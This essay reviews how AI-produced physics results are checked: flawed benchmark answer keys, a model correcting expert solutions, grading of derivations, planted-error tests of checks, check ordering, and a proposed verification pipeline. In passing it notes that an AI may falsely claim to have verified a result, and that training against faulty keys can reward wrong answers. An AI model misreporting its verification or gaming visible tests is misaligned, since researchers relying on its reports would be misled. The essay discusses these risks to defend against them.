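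The reviewers saw an AI-generated assessment before making their own, which may have influenced them. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and initially agreed on 71% of them. A third reviewer resolved the disagreements. Jump Trading, which two of the paper's authors are affiliated with, provided funding for the research. There is still strong evidence that these graders rejected many correct answers, because readers can check examples like the rope and the stars for themselves. The study cannot show how often the graders accepted wrong answers on the four benchmarks, because nobody reviewed the answers they accepted.

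Ansari and colleagues warn that training a model to score well against a faulty answer key may reward wrong answers and penalise correct reasoning.

### An AI that corrected the experts

Unpublished problems avoid the risk that a model reproduces an answer from its training data, but their solutions have had less scrutiny. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 such problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to gravity. A typical problem adapts a known method to a new case and would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 when it could search the web and run code, at an average cost of less than \$3 per problem. Without web search it solved 46.

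The team first thought Astra had made several more errors. After consulting the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions, and Astra's answers agreed with the corrected ones. The remaining failure was on a problem that asked for the equation behind a plotted curve, which none of the five agents solved.

The team ran each agent only once in each setting. An agent with a true success rate of 92% would get at least 49 of 50 right about 8% of the time, so the scores with and without web search may reflect the same ability. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, and the team could not rule out that the answers had leaked.

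Chandra and colleagues describe finding the faulty expert solutions by following up disagreements with Astra. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and the error could have gone unnoticed. To look for such errors, someone would have to re-derive a random sample of the matching answers too.

After the final runs, an automated analysis showed that two prompts had not fully specified their conventions, so the team also revised the key to accept the alternative conventions the agents had used. This is reasonable if the prompts were ambiguous, but it also changes the test after the team has seen the answers. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics research, has a good rule for such cases. When an answer disagrees with the key, its graders check both against the question and apply any resulting decision to every model.

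### Judging a long derivation

The grading considered only numerical answers, so Astra's score shows how often it reached the right number. One problem asks for three numbers and an analytical proof about a random walk, and an agent with the right numbers could get full marks even if its proof was faulty.

Grading the argument requires different rules. When a question asks for a derivation, *PHYRD* does not accept a correct formula alone. It accepts any valid route and ignores an intermediate mistake that the solution explicitly corrects, but not an unresolved contradiction in a necessary step. *PhysElite* (2026) gives each step 1 point if it is correct, 0.5 if the idea is right but the execution is flawed, and 0 if it is wrong or irrelevant. Partial credit is useful for comparing models but a poor way to decide whether to trust a result, because correct steps cannot compensate for a false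 one that the conclusion needs.

People are also inconsistent at finding that false step. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators reviewed 18 solutions. Any two annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on where the error first appeared. Asking several reviewers to name the faulty step, then having someone recalculate it, would be more informative than a vote on the whole solution.

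### Measuring what a check misses

A pass is hard to interpret without knowing how often the check misses errors. One way to estimate this is to take a correct result, plant errors in it and see which ones the check catches. For a ring of ten spins, with a tolerance of one in a million for the numerical comparisons, four planted errors give:

| Planted error | Compare at $K=0.1$ | Compare at $K=1$ | $Z=2^n$ at $K=0$ | All coefficients even |
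|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the second term | missed | caught | missed | caught |
| Subtract the second term | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| Use the open-chain formula | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| Double the whole formula | caught | caught | caught | missed |

The comparison at $K=1$ catches all four errors, but this doesn't show that it would catch every error. Even if the four were a random sample of realistic errors, a check that misses half of all errors would catch all four about 6% of the time. Catching thirty out of thirty would put the miss rate below about 10% with 95% confidence, and putting it below 1% would require catching about 300 out of 300.

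The table also shows which checks complement each other. The checks in the last two columns together miss the second and third errors, while the comparison at $K=0.1$ and the test for even coefficients together miss only the second.

Song and colleagues came close to such a test. They planted errors in their simulation files and found that checking for convergence caught none of them. But none of the studies covered here plants realistic errors to measure the miss rates of a whole set of checks, so using planted errors this way remains a proposal.

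Yeadon and colleagues point out the main weakness of inserting flaws, which is that they may not resemble the errors models make, so real mistakes are better test material than random changes. Schwartz's account describes several, including a formula from the wrong physical system and an omitted source of uncertainty. Whoever runs the check shouldn't know the number or location of the errors. The test set should also include correct results in unfamiliar forms, like the rope tension, to measure how often the check rejects a right answer.

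### The order of checks

Cheap checks should usually come first, but it also matters how much they catch. Suppose check A costs $c_A$ and catches a fraction $p_A$ of errors, and B costs $c_B$ and catches $p_B$. If their misses are unrelated, the average cost of testing a wrong result with A first is $c_A+(1-p_A)c_B$, because B is needed only if A misses the error. Comparing this with the cost of the opposite order shows that A should come first when

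$$\frac{p_A}{c_A}>\frac{p_B}{c_B}$$

A unit check that takes one minute and catches 10% of errors should come before a numerical comparison that takes 20 minutes and catches 60%. This order saves time only on wrong results, since correct ones have to go through every check.

The right checks also depend on the claim:

| Claim | Run first | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A value | units, sign and rough size | a second method with different software |
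| A formula | known limits and fresh random points | exact comparison, consistency conditions or a proof |
| A mechanism | whether the problem has the required structure | reading the code and timing it on larger cases |
| A simulation | whether every term is present, then the residual | a manufactured solution on several grids |
| A statement about nature | existing measurements | a new measurement |

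A practical sequence would be:

1. Before the AI starts, a person writes down the claim, the tolerance and the checks it must pass.
2. The AI develops its result using only the visible tests.
3. Once the result is final, a separate program runs the cheap checks and the withheld test points.
4. A person or a separately written program carries out the stronger checks, starting from the original problem and not from the AI's summary of it.
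5. Someone who knows the field reads the definitions and the central steps.
6. After any correction, the result goes through all the checks again, with new test points.

The program that runs the checks should also write the record, because an AI may falsely claim to have verified something. The record should contain the code, inputs, software versions and random seeds, as well as the tolerance and when it was set. It should also list failed runs and the number of candidates the AI tried, since a pass is weaker evidence after ten thousand attempts. Such records are uncommon. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems, most of them for computing and machine learning, and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

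Researchers already use parts of this sequence. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a set of 436 problems for which AI models could propose solutions but not approve them. Approval depended on a successful run of the code, a match with the textbook's printed answer, agreement among models from different developers and an expert's own derivation. Automatic reviewers raised too many false alarms, so an expert decided each case. Every repaired item went through all the checks again. TheoPhysEval shows that keeping answers unpublished is practical for 50 problems, and Schwartz's project shows that standard cross-checks can find errors the AI had missed. The full sequence, the single-use test points and the ordering rule are proposals, and nobody has measured how many errors they would catch together.
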